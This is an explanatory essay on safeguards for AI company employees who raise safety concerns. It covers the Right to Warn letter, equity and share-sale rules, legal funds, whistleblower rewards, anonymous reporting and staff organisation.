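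Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

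The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
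4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies. The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel first, but only once their company has an adequate one.

Under the first principle, which covers vested economic benefits, a company could not claw back a critic's vested equity or keep the critic out of a tender offer. It could probably still set a lower sales limit for all former staff, because that limit does not punish criticism. The principle does not cover unvested equity, which is most of what a current employee stands to lose.

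According to Futurism, OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and had an anonymous integrity hotline, while Google declined to respond. A company hotline meets at most part of the second principle, which also calls for a route to regulators and outside experts. OpenAI equalised its sales limits later that month, and Anthropic made narrower commitments on non-disparagement in October, but neither company appears to have adopted all four principles. Jacob Hilton, a signatory, pointed out that the public has no good way to tell whether a company keeps voluntary commitments.

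A letter published by CASMI, a machine intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for dwelling on legal agreements when they could have warned people about the dangers (CASMI's *The Open Letter*). The signatories named dangers only in general terms and described no specific failure at any company. But they said confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing more, and this was the problem they wanted companies to fix.

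### Rules for the equity itself

Few people seem to have published detailed proposals for how AI companies should run share sales. One proposal is the letter's first principle, and another is five senators' request that OpenAI give up any power to exclude critics from tender offers. In June 2024, OpenAI adopted equal sales limits and promised not to force anyone to sell, but only as a policy. No one is known to have proposed a fixed calendar of sales, an independent administrator or a right of appeal. These safeguards are inferred from the powers that companies hold.

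A contract could forbid the company to cancel vested equity, buy it back, or change this clause without the holder's consent. The company might object that it needs to recover equity from someone who steals its code, or to buy out small holders to stay below 2,000 registered holders. The contract could therefore allow cancellation without consent, but only after a court or arbitrator has found fraud or theft, and allow buyouts only under a rule fixed in advance, such as smallest holdings first. It could also require the company to pay the difference to people it buys out if its shares sell for more within two years.

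Equal terms would give former staff the same eligibility test, sales limit and dates as current staff. Unvested equity already gives staff a reason to stay, and vested equity is pay for work already done, which weakens the usual objection that companies want to reward people who stay. A more serious problem is that buyers' money may run short. Current staff without priority then have to keep some of their shares until a later sale, and the price may fall in the meantime.

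Another objection is that including former staff who have joined competitors could expose confidential information, but a company could offer them the same price, limit and date in a separate sale.

Equal terms protect critics only if eligibility depends on facts, such as length of service, and not on whether the company thinks someone has complied with its policies.

With a fixed calendar, the company would open a sale in the same month each year, so it could no longer bring a sale forward to reward staff or delay one while they were arguing with management. But the company can't guarantee that investors will want to buy, and if it buys the shares itself while hiding news that would raise their price, it risks a securities fraud claim. The calendar could let the company postpone a sale until it has found a buyer or disclosed the news, as long as the delay applies to everyone. The company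 could still misuse that power, but it would annoy its whole staff by doing so.

An independent administrator could decide who is eligible to sell shares. The company would send an outside firm each holder's service dates and vested holdings, identified by number instead of name, and the firm would apply criteria published before the sale. A firm paid by the company may do what the company wants, but a fixed contract that the company can't end early would help. The company could also write the criteria to exclude one person, for example by excluding everyone who left in a particular month, but publishing them would make this easier to notice.

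Anyone left out could have a right to written reasons and a quick appeal. The sale could still close on time, with the company setting aside money for the disputed shares, so that a single appeal would not hold up a sale for hundreds of people. If the example employee won, the company would have to buy the $1.05 million of shares she could have sold, at the original price. This deals with a weakness of going to court, where she might win little because she still owns the shares. It is also generous to her, since she could keep the shares if the price had risen and sell them at the old price if it had fallen, which would give the company a reason to settle appeals fast.

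Publishing exit terms would let people read them before accepting a job. The anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wanted the SEC to collect the company's agreements, and Senator Grassley asked OpenAI for copies, but publication would go further than either request. Some agreements settle private disputes, such as harassment complaints, and the people involved may want privacy. A company could protect that privacy by publishing only its standard form and the number of people who signed something stricter. Publication would not by itself stop a company from making threats, but OpenAI gave up its threat to cancel equity within a week of Vox's first report.

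### Lowering the cost of speaking

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends that AI employees who are thinking of quitting or blowing the whistle talk to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice. Good advice can prevent expensive mistakes, such as signing a release without understanding it. The law firm KKC says in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that some of its anonymous clients refused vested equity so that they could speak freely about what they had seen at AI companies. KKC does not say how many, and it has a commercial interest in such cases.

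A legal defence fund would pay for the dispute as well as the advice. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, the loser pays the winner's fees. If each side spends $500,000 and the employee has a 60% chance of winning, she faces a 40% chance of a $1 million bill. Her expected cost is $400,000, which few people would risk for access to one tender offer. A defence fund could take on that risk. Its lawyers would have to choose cases carefully and turn down weak claims, because the fund would soon run out of money if it often had to pay the other side's fees. The pending federal whistleblower bill would also bar companies from making staff agree to arbitration before a dispute arises, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

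Whistleblower rewards might replace lost equity if they are large enough, which a fund for legal fees does not do. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, perhaps 10% to 30%, as the SEC does. Financial incentives played a role in 27% of the cases they studied, even though rewards were rarely available. To match the example employee's $5 million of vested equity, the penalty would have to be about $17 million at a 30% share or $50 million at 10%. Employees who revealed a danger that breaks no law would get no reward. The federal bill offers no rewards, and Congress typically creates them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI (Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*).

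California legislators have considered rewards of 15% to 33% for people who report privacy violations. The National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) objects that staff would have an incentive to hand over sensitive information even while their company was working to comply, and that the law would protect them even if their report had no merit. But a false report earns nothing, because the reward comes out of a penalty. The bill also requires anyone claiming a reward to have a lawyer, who would have little reason to take a hopeless case. The information would go to a regulator, which is less damaging to a company than having it published in a newspaper.

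Anonymous reporting protects critics because a company can't exclude someone it can't identify, but staying anonymous is hard. Alexander warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, on the theory that people reread a document while agonising over whether to leak it. A company can also easily guess who went to a regulator if that person had already complained internally under her own name. It therefore matters that the Right to Warn signatories asked staff to use an internal process first only if it is anonymous.

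An investigation can also expose the employee who prompted it. If an auditor arrives soon after a report that only four people could have made, the company has four suspects. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that auditors choose whom to audit partly at random, so that an audit no longer proves that anyone complained. They measure the protection by δ, the most that one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. Seeing the audits can then add at most δ/2 to the company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed a report. If δ is 0.1 and the company starts with a 50% chance of being right, it can reach at most 55%. If the same person may have filed three reports, the limit rises to 65%.

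Randomness also leads auditors to the wrong targets. The simplest method is to ignore the reports some of the time and pick a target at random. With ten possible targets and a δ of 0.1, the auditor would have to do this at least 89% of the time. It would then audit the most-reported target at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% if it always ignored the reports. Richter and Kusner's own method, which adds random noise to a running count of reports, does much better in their simulations. But it works well only when one target has clearly more reports than the others, and that gap could take a long time to emerge in an industry with a handful of leading companies.

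Anonymous reports may be false, and nobody is accountable for them. Beri and Baker suggest letting people report through a lawyer or an online platform, either of which could pass on an investigator's questions without revealing who made the report.

Employees can also put some of their wealth beyond the company's reach by giving it to charity. A pledge alone does not do this, because the donor keeps the shares until the transfer, which a private company may have to approve. An employer could let staff donate at any time and promise not to cancel a matching gift if the donor resigns or criticizes the company. If the company objects to having shareholders it has not chosen, it could agree on one charitable fund to receive all the donated shares and sell them at the next opportunity.

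### Staff organisation

A company can quietly exclude one critic from a share sale, but would struggle to exclude hundreds of researchers it needs. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition in September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and urged people who were staying to think about how to use their leverage.

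Alexander argues that AI researchers could get much of what a union offers without formally creating one. He points out that some safety demands, such as audits or better staffing of safety teams, are also about working conditions, so US labour law would protect even two employees who made them together. If a demand is not about working conditions, employees can still strike over it but lose their legal protection against being fired. He thinks this matters little because top researchers are so hard to replace that a company would negotiate with a dozen of them whatever the law allowed.

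Alexander also suggests deals between staff at rival companies. If OpenAI told its researchers to build a harder-to-monitor type of model before Anthropic did, they could refuse and ask their counterparts at Anthropic to do the same. He admits that this example may be on the edge of what is legal. Meta or a Chinese company could still build the model.

He does not discuss share sales, but their terms affect pay, so staff could plausibly bargain over them too. Current employees would have to be willing to use some of their bargaining power for former employees, and equal terms can cost current employees money when there are too few buyers. But most of them will leave one day and could then benefit from equal terms themselves.

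Staff pressure has sometimes worked. It contributed to OpenAI's changes to its sale rules in June 2024, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe a later dispute. Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise in May 2026, partly because of a planned deal with the US military, but Google made the deal anyway (Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*). Organisers may fear for their jobs. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), a Meta employee in London who was recruiting colleagues for a union would speak only anonymously.

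Companies can object that organised staff might shield people who leak secrets. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. Alexander thinks the accusations were false and that OpenAI would have been more careful if its staff had been organised. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, which is an argument for independent review of such cases. A staff group could ask for that review without defending anyone who had leaked trade secrets.

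A harder problem is that most members of any staff group will own shares. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff acted together to reverse a board decision that had put a large payout at risk. A group that staff join out of concern for safety is less likely to do this than a union of the whole workforce, but it will also be smaller and less powerful.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop work on making AI more capable if a set condition is met. If the condition were that enough others had signed, nobody would have to stop work alone. Signing publicly could still mark someone as a troublemaker before the pledge took effect. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until then, but this would make the pledge less striking to the public and to governments.

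### Safeguards and levers compared

The table assumes that the company keeps to each rule.

| Safeguard | Cancelling or buying out vested equity | Exclusion from a sale | Worse limits or dates for former staff | Loss of unvested equity | Interest in a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban on clawback and forced redemption | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
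| Equal terms for former staff | No effect | Helps if eligibility depends on facts | Prevents them | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed calendar of sales | No effect | No effect | Prevents selective delays | No effect | No effect |
| Independent administrator | No effect | Prevents most cases | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reasons and appeal | No effect | Corrects it afterwards | No effect | No effect | No effect |
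| Published exit terms | Exposes threats | Exposes written threats | Exposes them if included | No effect | No effect |
| Legal defence fund | Helps her contest it | Helps her contest it | Little effect | Helps if her dismissal was illegal | No effect |
| Whistleblower rewards | Compensate if the penalty is large | Compensate if the penalty is large | Compensate if the penalty is large | Compensate if the penalty is large | May outweigh it |
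| Anonymous reporting | Prevents retaliation while she is unidentified | Prevents retaliation while she is unidentified | No effect | Prevents retaliation while she is unidentified | No effect |
| Completed gifts to charity | Protect what she gave | Protect what she gave | Protect what she gave | No effect | She may still want the charity to gain |
| Staff organisation | Deters it | Deters it | Can bargain over them | Can deter dismissal | May strengthen it |

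### Why the equity rules leave the interest in a higher price

If a company adopted all six equity rules and its staff trusted it completely, the chance of exclusion in the earlier calculation of the cost of speaking out would fall to zero, but the other two terms would stay the same.

| | Cost before the rules | Cost after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Still employed | $3.3 million | $3.05 million |
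| Leaving, told to sign | $2.05 million | $50,000 |
| Already gone | About $237,000 | About $40,000 |

The rules would help most for someone leaving under an explicit threat. They would do little for a current employee who expects to lose her job, because she would still lose $3 million of unvested equity. In every row, the remaining cost includes the fall in the value of the shares she keeps, because a company's promise not to interfere with her shares can't stop her warning from lowering their price.

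She keeps this interest as long as she holds the shares. If she starts with $5 million of vested equity and sells 28% of her remaining shares in each yearly sale, she will still hold about $1.9 million after three sales, assuming a constant price and no cutbacks. A higher cap would let her sell faster, but OpenAI's October 2025 sale suggests that many people would choose not to.

A company could instead pay cash rather than equity to the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, or require them to sell their shares before taking the job. This too is an inference, not a published proposal. It would make hiring harder, because a researcher who joined a rival could earn far more if its shares rose. The company could make up part of the difference with higher salaries, and only for the few people whose judgment matters most. Some might accept these terms, given that one METR researcher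 chose to sell all their OpenAI equity.
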